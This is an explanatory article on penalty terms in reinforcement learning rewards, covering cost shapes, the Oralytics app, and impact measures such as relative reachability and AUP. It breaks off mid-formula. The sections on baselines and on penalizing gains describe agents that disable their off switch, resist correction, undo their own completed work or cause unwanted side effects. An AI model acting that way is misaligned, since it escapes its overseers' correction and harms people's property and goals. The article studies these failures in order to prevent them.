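# Scaling penalties for costly actions in reinforcement learning rewards

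## What a cost term does in a reinforcement learning reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. Designers often calculate the reward by adding points for progress on the task and subtracting a cost term, or penalty, for what the system did to get there, such as the force a robot applied, the dose of a drug, or the messages an app sent. How fast the penalty grows with the size of the action strongly influences whether the trained system acts moderately, does nothing, or goes to an extreme.

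### States, actions and returns

A robot arm has to move boxes from one side of a room to the other, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The arm and the program that controls it are the agent, and everything else in the room is the environment. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$ (the positions of the arm's joints, the box and the vase) and picks an action $a$ (the torques, or turning forces, at the arm's motors). The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number given by a reward function $r(s,a)$. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick actions in each state, and training is a search for a better policy.

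Better means a higher return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends and favours agents that finish sooner. In his example, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. That reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

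The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, so it can be used to compare actions in the same state (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). A cost term changes what a well-trained agent does only if it changes which action has the highest action value in a state.

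### The penalised reward

With a cost term, the agent trains on

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the task reward, which for the arm is 1 for a delivered box. The cost term $c(s,a)$ is zero or positive. It depends on the state as well as the action, since the same swing of the arm may be harmless in empty air but dangerous next to a person. The penalty weight $\lambda$ converts units of cost into units of reward. (Some authors write it as $\mu$, or as $1/R$, where $R$ is an exchange rate.) At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and as $\lambda$ grows, the task reward matters less relative to the penalty.

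Because the return is a sum, the agent maximises its discounted task reward minus $\lambda$ times its discounted cost, and it receives the difference as one number. A cost term therefore discourages an action without forbidding it, since the action is still worth taking if it adds more task reward than penalty.

Murphy's figures show how such a penalty works. Suppose the arm can deliver the box in 15 steps by going through the vase or in 17 steps by going round it. On task reward alone, going through is worth 0.860 and going round 0.843, so the best policy breaks the vase for a gain of less than 0.02. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.01 for knocking the vase over, which happens at step eight, the value of the direct route falls to about 0.851, which is still higher than that of the detour. A penalty of 0.02 lowers it to 0.842, so the best policy goes round. But if the detour took 30 steps,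 it would be worth only 0.74, and the best policy would again break the vase despite the 0.02 penalty.

Real benchmarks have the same structure. In Humanoid, a benchmark published by the Farama Foundation, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Each action is a set of 17 torques between −0.4 and 0.4. The foundation's *mo humanoid* splits the reward into a part for forward speed and a part for control cost, and recovers the ordinary benchmark by weighting them 1.25 and 0.1. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so only the ratio of the weights matters, and $\lambda$ is effectively 0.1/1.25 = 0.08. This value depends on the units of speed and torque. For users who bring their own robot, the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a control-cost weight of 0 for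 prototyping and increasing it as needed.

### Four shapes

Let $x$ be the action size, the quantity the designer penalizes, such as torque, dose, number of calls, or amount of change made to the room. Let $k$ be a positive constant and $C$ a maximum. The marginal cost is the extra cost of making the action slightly larger. Most cost terms designers use have one of four shapes.

| Shape | Formula | Marginal cost | Cost at $x=2$ and $x=4$ ($k=1$, $C=3$) |
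|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $c = k$ if $x > 0$, and $0$ if $x = 0$ | Zero once the agent acts at all | 1 and 1 |
| Linear | $c = kx$ | $k$ at every size | 2 and 4 |
| Quadratic | $c = kx^2$ | $2kx$, rising with size | 4 and 16 |
| Capped | $c = \min(kx, C)$ | $k$ up to the cap, then zero | 2 and 3 |

The capped formula in the table limits a linear cost, but a designer can also cap a quadratic one. Cost shapes can also be combined. For example, a broker who charges a flat fee plus a percentage imposes both a fixed cost and a linear one. *Timing is Everything* (2022) studies costs of this general kind, with transaction costs and fuel as its examples. Every action in its setting has at least some minimum cost, so an agent that acts at every step accumulates a large total cost. The paper therefore has the agent learn when to act as well as how strongly.

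### Costs the designer can name

Designers use this formula for two different purposes. Often they know which cost concerns them and can measure it, as with energy, dose or fuel. Messages to a patient are another example, although their harm is harder to see.

Oralytics is a phone app, linked to an electric toothbrush with sensors, that decides twice a day whether to send its user a message encouraging them to brush. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, worked out its reward. They scored each session by the seconds of brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, up to a limit of 180 so that the algorithm would not push people to over-brush. They believed that a message could not make the next session worse. Too many messages, though, might annoy people or teach them to ignore the app. So the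 algorithm's reward was the brushing score minus a cost $C$. When the app sends nothing, $C$ is zero. When it sends a message,

$$C = \xi_1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\bar{B} > 111 \text{ and } \bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\bar{A} > 0.8]$$

$\bar{B}$ is the user's average brushing score over the past week and $\bar{A}$ is the share of recent occasions on which the app sent a message, both weighted towards the most recent days. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cost is fixed and applies only in certain states, and the weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ scale it as $\lambda$ does. People who already brush well face the lower threshold because the team expected them to lose patience sooner.

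The cost term $C$ in Oralytics is a rough, hand-made estimate of the future brushing lost when a message irritates the user. Oralytics needs this estimate because it runs on a contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks the action with the best immediate reward and does not model how today's message affects the user next week. The team chose a bandit because each person supplies only 140 noisy decisions, which they judged too few to fit a fuller model. A full reinforcement learning agent would account for the lost brushing in its value function.

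Trella and colleagues tested the weights in simulated studies of 72 users and judged the results by brushing alone, excluding the cost term. Setting both weights to zero did worst in every simulated environment. The best non-zero weights varied, and were larger when habituation was stronger (users grew less responsive to messages). The team planned to use 100 for each. With those weights, a message to a good brusher who has had messages on more than 80 per cent of recent occasions incurs a penalty of 200. This exceeds the maximum brushing score, so no effect of the message could offset it.

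The simulations deserve some caution. They used brushing data from 13 people who had received no messages, so the researchers had to impute how users would respond to messages. The researchers also made simulated users less responsive under the same threshold conditions that trigger the penalty. The penalty should therefore help in the simulations, even if real people don't tire at those thresholds.

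*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial itself, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the trial's reward, which has the same form. One algorithm with one reward served every participant, so the trial offers no comparison between people with and without the penalty. The algorithm did learn that messages were ineffective in some situations. One example was the morning for someone who had averaged about 100 seconds of brushing, had received messages 45 per cent of the time and had opened the app the day before. The brushing and message figures are both below the thresholds of the 2022 design, so the penalty would not have applied in that situation.

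### Costs the designer cannot list

The Oralytics team knew which harm they feared, and the designer of the robot arm knows about the vase and can set a penalty for knocking it over. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) began with this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where a robot moving a box knocks over a vase of water in its path. They granted that a penalty for the vase would deal with it, but worried about how many other "vases" there are. The robot might short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may have no feasible way to identify every such disruption in advance, let alone choose a penalty for each.

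This happens because the written reward is a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants and may differ from it. The arm's designer wants the box moved across the room and the rest of the room left intact, but the reward is 1 for delivering the box whether or not the vase breaks. Amodei and colleagues call this equal treatment implicit indifference. An agent trained on this reward will prefer to break the vase if doing so gives any advantage on the task, even saving two steps. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward does not account for.

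A better learning algorithm does not fix a misspecified reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents small simulated test environments, including one that checks whether an agent avoids side effects that are hard to reverse. After some tuning, two standard algorithms learned to optimise the visible reward quite well, but they failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The paper describes this as expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for such problems.

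Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other approaches, penalizing change in general. The formula stays the same, but $c(s,a)$ now measures how much the agent alters the world or its own options, which makes it an impact penalty. They wanted the robot to prefer ways of moving the box that disturb less, or to work within a limited "budget" of impact, rather than to have no impact at all. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents a later method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

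Amodei and colleagues reasoned that changes that the reward doesn't mention will do harm on average, because the present state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want. That is plausible for offices, but there are exceptions. They conceded that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and an impact penalty may penalize that one too. They also considered leaving each designer to handle side effects task by task, but argued that a general solution might carry over between tasks, since knocking over furniture is probably bad in a great many of them.

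Turner and colleagues add another reason for a cost term, which is that penalizing impact gives designers time to correct the reward. Designers usually write a reward, watch what the agent does, and then fix the reward. This works if the factory robot went to the wrong place, but not if it broke an expensive machine. An impact penalty also changes the meaning of $\lambda$. When the cost is energy, the weight can be based on what energy is worth. For an impact penalty, Turner and colleagues loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how wrong the written reward might be, which no instrument measures.

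The two purposes overlap in practice. *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) mentions penalties on very large torques and on carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment, which a designer can specify beforehand. It also describes effects outside the modelled environment, such as a news recommender that optimises for clicks and changes how editors write headlines. An impact penalty computed from the agent's state cannot account for those effects, just as $c(s,a)$ will not register the loss of the vase if the arm's state has no entry for it.

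### The designer's decisions

Whichever purpose the cost serves, the designer first needs a number for the size of the action. This is readily available for torque or messages. Impact requires a baseline, the state or action against which to measure change, which is often the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. The designer then chooses the shape of the cost and whether to cap it. Because an agent acts many times, the designer must also decide how costs add up over an episode and whether one broken vase counts once or at every step afterwards. It makes sense to set $\lambda$ only after these choices, because a weight that suits one measure and shape may be far off for another. Some methods then adjust the weight during training, using the costs they measure. Finally, the designer must test the trained agent for damage and for the inaction trap, in which the agent avoids penalties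 by not doing the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses three of these choices for impact penalties, the baseline, the measure of deviation from it and the strength of the penalty, and finds each of them difficult in practice.

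## Measuring the size of an action

The main difficulty in measuring the action size $x$ is choosing a unit when $x$ is torque, dose or the number of tool calls. If $x$ is impact, the designer has to calculate it by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and some of the obvious comparisons reward strange behaviour.

### Torque, dose and calls

Suppose a robot earns a task reward of 0.5 for fetching a tool 2 metres away and pays a linear cost on distance, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$. The penalty is 0.2, so the trip is worth making. If the code is rewritten in feet with the same $\lambda$, the distance becomes 6.56, the penalty rises to 0.66, and the best policy is to stay put. With a quadratic cost, the penalty would rise from 0.4 to 4.3. The policy should not depend on the choice of units, because the physical task is the same.

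If a new unit multiplies every measurement by $m$, a linear penalty grows by a factor of $m$ and a quadratic one by $m^2$, so the designer has to divide $\lambda$ by the same factor to compensate. It is safer to divide the measurement by a reference size in the same unit, such as the largest distance the robot can travel. Two metres out of ten and 6.56 feet out of 32.8 both equal 0.2.

Counts have a similar problem. A tool call has no unit, but the designer still decides what counts as one call. An agent penalized for each call will favor one request for a hundred records over a hundred small requests. This is fine if the penalty is meant to limit the overhead of calls, but not if it is meant to limit how much data the agent reads.

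Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, argue that changing a robot's acceleration unit from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared should not change the best policy. (One of the former is about 11,800 of the latter, so a quadratic cost on acceleration would grow 140 million times.) Their subject is a regularizer, a term that pulls the policy towards a preferred form. The usual one rewards entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The value of a state becomes

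$$V(s) = \max_{\pi_s}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_s}[Q(s,a)] - \tau\,\Omega(\pi_s)$$

where $\Omega$ is the negative of the entropy and the temperature $\tau$ weights it, much as $\lambda$ weights a cost. With $n$ actions available, the entropy bonus can reach $\tau \log n$, so an agent gains from passing through states that merely offer more actions. In one of their examples, the agent can finish at once or move to a state with $n$ further actions, and every path pays the same. It finishes at once with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is a third when $n$ is 2 and a tenth when $n$ is 9.

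To fix this, they divide the regularizer by its range, the difference between its highest and lowest possible values in that state. The probability of finishing immediately is then one third for any $n$. They prove that the range grows with the number of actions for a broad class of regularizers, including entropy.

For continuous actions such as torques, the highest possible entropy depends on the width of the allowed interval, and therefore on the unit. A common method of automatically adjusting the temperature sets a fixed entropy target per action dimension. If the actions run only from −0.005 to 0.005, no policy can be random enough to reach that target, and the temperature rises without limit. Mohammadpour and colleagues instead set the target as a fraction of the way from the least random policy to the most random one. On a standard set of simulated control tasks with a fixed temperature,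 their version performed at least as well as the ordinary one and often better. In the draft submitted for review, they also report higher median rewards on a drug-design task in which the number of available actions varies from state to state. They left making the method fully independent of action scale to later work, partly because the optimiser and the loss function also depend on scale.

These experiments concern randomness in the policy, so they are only indirect evidence about torque or dose. But there too, a single weight tuned for the whole task cannot correct for a range that changes between states. Whether a penalty should be scaled by the range depends on the harm. The danger of a dose depends on how much the patient tolerates, so it makes sense to divide by that patient's maximum. But a joule of electricity costs the same whether a weak motor or a strong one uses it, so dividing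 by the motor's maximum would understate the cost of the strong motor's energy.

### The world with the AI on and off

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed an impact measure meant to work even for a very powerful system. Their AI maximises $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its goal, $R$ its impact and $\mu$ the penalty weight. $R$ compares the future in which an event $X$ happens and the AI switches on with the future in which $X$ doesn't happen ($\neg X$) and the AI stays off. To make both futures possible, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

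The two futures will always differ in some way, if only in where the atoms are. So they describe the world by a very large number of coarse variables, perhaps billions, chosen to have little to do with one another. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that was taking over the world would, they hope, disturb at least some of these. If $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in world $w$, one version of the measure is

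$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

If the only variable is whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down, $R$ is the difference between two probabilities. For example, if the AI estimates that the chance of a rise is 52 per cent if it is off and 55 per cent if it is on, $R$ is 0.03. This version of $R$ can never exceed 1, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than that.

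Because $R$ is based on probabilities, it stays small when an action has large but unpredictable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a very close election. Nobody could have predicted that from the breakfast, so the probabilities hardly change.

They offer no algorithm or experiment, and an agent would need a probability model of most of the world to calculate $R$. They also sketch other measures. One is how much switching on the AI changes the expected score on any of a large set of different utility functions (numerical scores for how good an outcome is). Later researchers turned a related idea into a measure that small agents can compute, based on what the agent is still able to do.

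### Relative reachability

An agent in a small simulated world could measure the size of an action by counting how many things differ from before. But *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) points out that this count does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it irreversibly in a corner, because one box has moved in both cases.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options instead. They define the reachability $R(x;y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as the highest expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$ that any policy achieves, where $N$ is the number of steps the journey takes and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 1 and the outcomes of actions are certain, reachability is 1 when the agent can get there at all and 0 when it cannot. If the agent is now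 in state $x$ and the baseline state is $b$, relative reachability is the average loss over all $n$ states $y$:

$$\text{RR}(x, b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\ R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big)$$

Suppose an agent can stand on the left or right of a room, and a vase in the room can be intact or broken, which makes four states. With the vase intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts six out of reach, for 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both.

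With $\gamma_r$ below 1, states that are still reachable but further away also count as a partial loss, so the agent receives a penalty for reversible changes too. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is practical only in very small worlds, because it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other.

### An AUP penalty by hand

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function $R_i$ and action values $Q_i$. Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

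$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The agent asks, for each auxiliary goal, how well it could do from now on if it took action $a$ and how well if it did nothing for one step, and adds up the differences. It never pursues the auxiliary goals. They don't have to include what the designer really wants either, and in the experiments Turner and colleagues generated them at random.

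Return to the robot arm with the vase in its path, and give it two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and reaching the far wall. Suppose it has learned these action values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push through the vase | Start going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 6 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Reach the far wall | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Pushing through the vase gives a penalty of $|0-6| + |5-4| = 7$, while going around it gives a penalty of $|5.5-6| + |4.5-4| = 1$. The vase accounts for most of the difference, although nobody told the agent that vases matter.

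AUP can reproduce relative reachability under certain conditions, because an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 elsewhere acts like one term in that measure. AUP needs far less computation when there are few auxiliary goals, since the agent learns one set of action values per goal.

### What to compare against

Both measures need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that it can be chosen separately from the measure of deviation. Researchers have mostly considered three baselines.

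| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Unwanted incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state when it began | prevent changes that others make |
| Inaction | the state if it had never acted | undo the results of its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | the state if it had done nothing at the last step | leave earlier harm unrepaired |

The starting state is the natural first choice of baseline, and it works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, it penalizes the agent for changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues built a test in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so it counts as a deviation from the starting state. Agents trained with this baseline and either relative reachability or the AUP measure took the dish off the belt, even though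 this didn't help them reach their goal.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that world as well. But this inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 per step, an agent that rescues the vase and then stands still for 15 steps finishes with 35 points. If it instead puts the vase straight back on the belt after collecting the 50 points, it finishes with nearly 50, and the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and their agents did it under most versions of the penalty with this baseline. The main exception was relative reachability with $\gamma_r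 = 1$. The agent can always put the vase back, so this version treats the rescue as reversible and gives no penalty for the agent to offset.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop offsetting. At each step, the agent compares acting with not acting from its current state. It is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. Afterwards the vase is safe whether or not the agent acts, so leaving it alone has no penalty. The no-op always has a penalty of zero. This baseline needs a forward simulation to register harm that occurs several steps after an action, such as placing a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues adopted it in the later version of their paper, where it avoided both the sushi and the vase problem.

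Turner and colleagues also explain the assumption about the world behind each choice. The starting state suits a room that people have already arranged as they like it. Inaction suits a world where existing processes will produce what people want. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

### Whether to charge for gains

The formula for relative reachability contains a $\max(0, \cdot)$, so only losses count. AUP takes the absolute value, so it penalizes the arm for getting closer to the far wall as well as for breaking the vase. In the example above, half of the detour's penalty comes from a gain. This seems perverse at first, because nobody minds if the agent becomes better at what its designer wants.

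Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses so that the agent has less reason to resist correction. Suppose the designer is about to switch the arm off. If the arm does nothing, it can achieve none of its goals, and both auxiliary values are 0. If it disables the switch, they stay at 6 and 4. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, because neither value is lower than if the arm had done nothing. AUP's penalty is 10, the sum of the two differences.

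Turner had worked through a similar case in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 forum post published under the name TurnTrout. In that case, the agent is 95 per cent sure that a human will try to switch it off. The scaled penalty is 1.9 if the agent disables the switch and 0.1 if it shuts itself down. The task can never be worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. It also has a small reason not to shut itself down unprompted. Reviewing the post later, Turner emphasized power. An agent has reason to hurt people mainly when doing so makes it better able to reach its own goals, so penalizing gains in that ability removes the motive.

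In a comment on the post, Victoria Krakovna worried that penalizing gains could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. She also pointed out that the shutdown button in the test could represent a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The penalty is the same in both cases, and the agent would need more information to tell them apart.

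Her team's experiments partly support both sides. With the inaction baseline, agents using the versions of relative reachability and AUP that penalized only losses disabled the off switch, while agents using the versions that penalized all changes did not. But the result depends on how the test represents an interruption. Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not hold in another environment, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. They also repeat that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes.

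Either rule works with either measure, so a designer can choose based on the danger. Penalizing gains makes most sense for an agent that could plausibly resist correction or gather resources. For a warehouse robot that can do neither, it mostly penalizes doing the job well.

### Dividing by something

The 7 points for breaking the vase have no natural meaning, because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. If the designer paid ten times as much for each auxiliary goal, the best way to pursue it would be the same, but the penalty would be 70. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total the agent could achieve by doing nothing for one step:

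$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

For the arm, SCALE is $6 + 4 = 10$, so the scaled penalties are 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent loses 0.35 for pushing through the vase and 0.05 for going around it. Multiplying both auxiliary rewards by ten leaves these numbers unchanged.

Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards does change the scaled penalties. If each auxiliary goal gives an extra reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ every action value rises by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The differences between action values stay the same, so PENALTY is still 7, but SCALE rises to 30. The scaled penalty for breaking a vase therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.23, even though the extra reward has nothing to do with vases.

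Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide an action's penalty by that of some mild action. They prove that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the result unchanged. If twitching a joint has a penalty of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 14 for breaking the vase and 2 for the detour, before and after either change. Neither version corrects for rescaling just one goal. Multiplying the reward for the flowers by a hundred would make the far wall almost irrelevant to the penalty.

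TurnTrout's post has a more elaborate form of the mild action. The designer builds a device that, on a signal from the agent, uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for sending that signal is the impact unit, and the designer gives the agent a budget of $N$ units, so each penalty becomes $\text{PENALTY}/(N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit})$. This is easier to interpret than a bare $\lambda$, but it gives the agent an incentive to make paperclip production more disruptive, which would increase the unit and shrink its other penalties. The post therefore applies a flat penalty of 1.01, just above the maximum task reward, to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. In case the device has an unexpectedly large effect, the designer can use the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions as the unit.

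A small unit is the cautious option, but it can stop the agent from acting. One commenter imagined that people fully accept the paperclip device but become slightly more likely to switch the agent off if it does anything else. Every useful action would then be far larger than the unit. If the unit falls to zero, the rule gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01, so the agent does nothing.

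The later version of AUP in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's paper drops SCALE and divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals. Adding more goals no longer automatically increases the penalty, but the penalty again depends on the size of the auxiliary rewards, so $\lambda$ has to be set to compensate.

### Objections to baselines and deviation measures

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans describe several problems that better scaling would not solve. One is that doing nothing can be disastrous. An agent that stops steering on a motorway will crash, so the no-op is a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues had raised a similar case, in which a car on a winding road crashes by default. A penalty for losses relative to the crash would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in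 the car. AUP also works badly if it compares with the crash, because keeping the car on the road preserves many abilities and so counts as a large gain.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reply that a baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default and need not be safe. It is meant to filter out bad outcomes that the agent did not cause. This is a fair answer for the sushi example, where other people are responsible for what happens, but it doesn't help much with the car, where the agent's own inaction causes the crash. A baseline such as "follow the road" would help, but someone who understands driving has to write it, and the general measure was meant to save designers that kind of work. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to future research.

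Offsetting is harder to rule out than the example of the vase on the belt suggests, because some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with forward simulation, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

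That brings back the problem of an agent destroying the vase it has rescued. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposed fix, to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, and find three problems with it. A reward big enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be big enough to make it ignore side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that is still receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest instead using a causal model, which would protect the consequences of the task (the rescued vase) and leave the agent free to reverse everything else (the open door). They call this an open problem for tasks without a clear goal state.

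Another objection is that in chaotic environments, any movement changes the details of what follows, so every action deviates greatly from the baseline. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers $\lambda$, receives too small a penalty for real damage. Lindner and colleagues think the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting consequences, because they can foresee more of these differences. Coarser variables help only in part, since weather is chaotic even at a coarse scale. The most promising remedy they discuss is Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, which averages over disturbances that do not come from the agent. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had implemented it. Measuring abilities may already avoid some of the problem, because different clouds leave most goals as achievable as before, and AUP did reduce side effects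 in a chaotic game that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used.

The most fundamental objection is that an action's size does not measure its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that controls a chemical plant, earning reward for output and paying a penalty for the mass of waste released. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces more waste that is harmless. The agent chooses the toxic reaction. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one still favours the toxic reaction. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

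A defender of AUP could answer that mass is a bad measure, and that poisoning the surroundings would reduce the agent's ability to pursue many auxiliary goals. But in his post, Turner explicitly uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for what people can achieve, and a gas that harms people and leaves machinery alone may barely affect the agent's abilities. The designer could add auxiliary goals that depend on people's health, or follow a suggestion of Krakovna and colleagues and learn from human feedback which states matter most. Lindner and colleagues accept that such values can be built into the measure, but nobody yet knows how to specify them reliably, and getting them wrong is the same kind of mistake as writing a bad reward. Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, in which case the score only has to be good enough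 to identify the actions worth asking about.

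## Choosing how the cost grows with size

The shape of a penalty controls how the agent's best action changes as larger actions become more valuable. With a quadratic penalty, the best action grows gradually. With a linear or fixed penalty, it can stay at zero until the value passes a threshold, then jump to the largest action available.

### When every unit is worth the same

Suppose every unit of action adds $w$ to the return, and the agent can choose any size $x$ from 0 up to a limit $U$. It does best by maximising

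$$w x - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ already includes the penalty weight. Without a cost, the total rises with every extra unit, so the agent goes to $U$ however small $w$ is.

A linear cost $kx$ leaves a net reward of $(w-k)x$. If $w$ is below $k$, every unit lowers the reward, so the best size is 0. If $w$ is above $k$, every unit raises it, so the best size is $U$. A size in between is optimal only when $w = k$, and then all sizes tie.

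The quadratic cost can be written as $\tfrac{1}{2}rx^2$, where $r$ is a constant, not the reward. The marginal cost is then $rx$, which starts at zero and rises with $x$. The agent gains by enlarging the action until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, at $rx = w$. The best size is therefore $w/r$, or the limit $U$ if $w/r$ is larger.

A fixed cost $F$ is the same for an action of any size. So if the agent acts at all, it chooses size $U$, and it acts only if $wU$ exceeds $F$. The table gives the best sizes for $U = 10$, $k = 1$, $r = 1/4$ and $F = 10$.

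| Worth of each unit, $w$ | No cost | Linear | Quadratic | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When $w$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, an agent with a linear cost goes from doing nothing to taking the maximum action, while an agent with a quadratic cost increases its action by less than one unit. The linear and fixed costs happen to give the same actions here, but if the designer raises the limit $U$ to 20, the linear threshold stays at 1 and the fixed-cost threshold falls to 0.5, because the agent can spread the fixed cost over more units.

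A designer can also combine a fixed and a quadratic cost, for instance when a drug requires a clinic visit and becomes more toxic at higher doses. With $F = 2$ and $r = 1/4$, acting at the best size earns $w^2/(2r) - F = 2w^2 - 2$. The agent does nothing until $w$ reaches 1, jumps to a size of 4, and then increases the size gradually as $w$ grows.

### The convex conjugate rule

An agent that acts many times faces a different $w$ in every state. A push on a pole that is about to fall is worth more than the same push on a pole that is standing still. Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2019), in *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints*, derived a general formula for the best action in this setting, and Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, state it as a theorem. In the notation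 used here, it reads

$$\pi^*(s) = \nabla c^*\big(w(s)\big), \qquad w(s) = B(s)^\top \nabla V^*(s), \qquad c^*(w) = \max_x\,[\,w x - c(x)\,]$$

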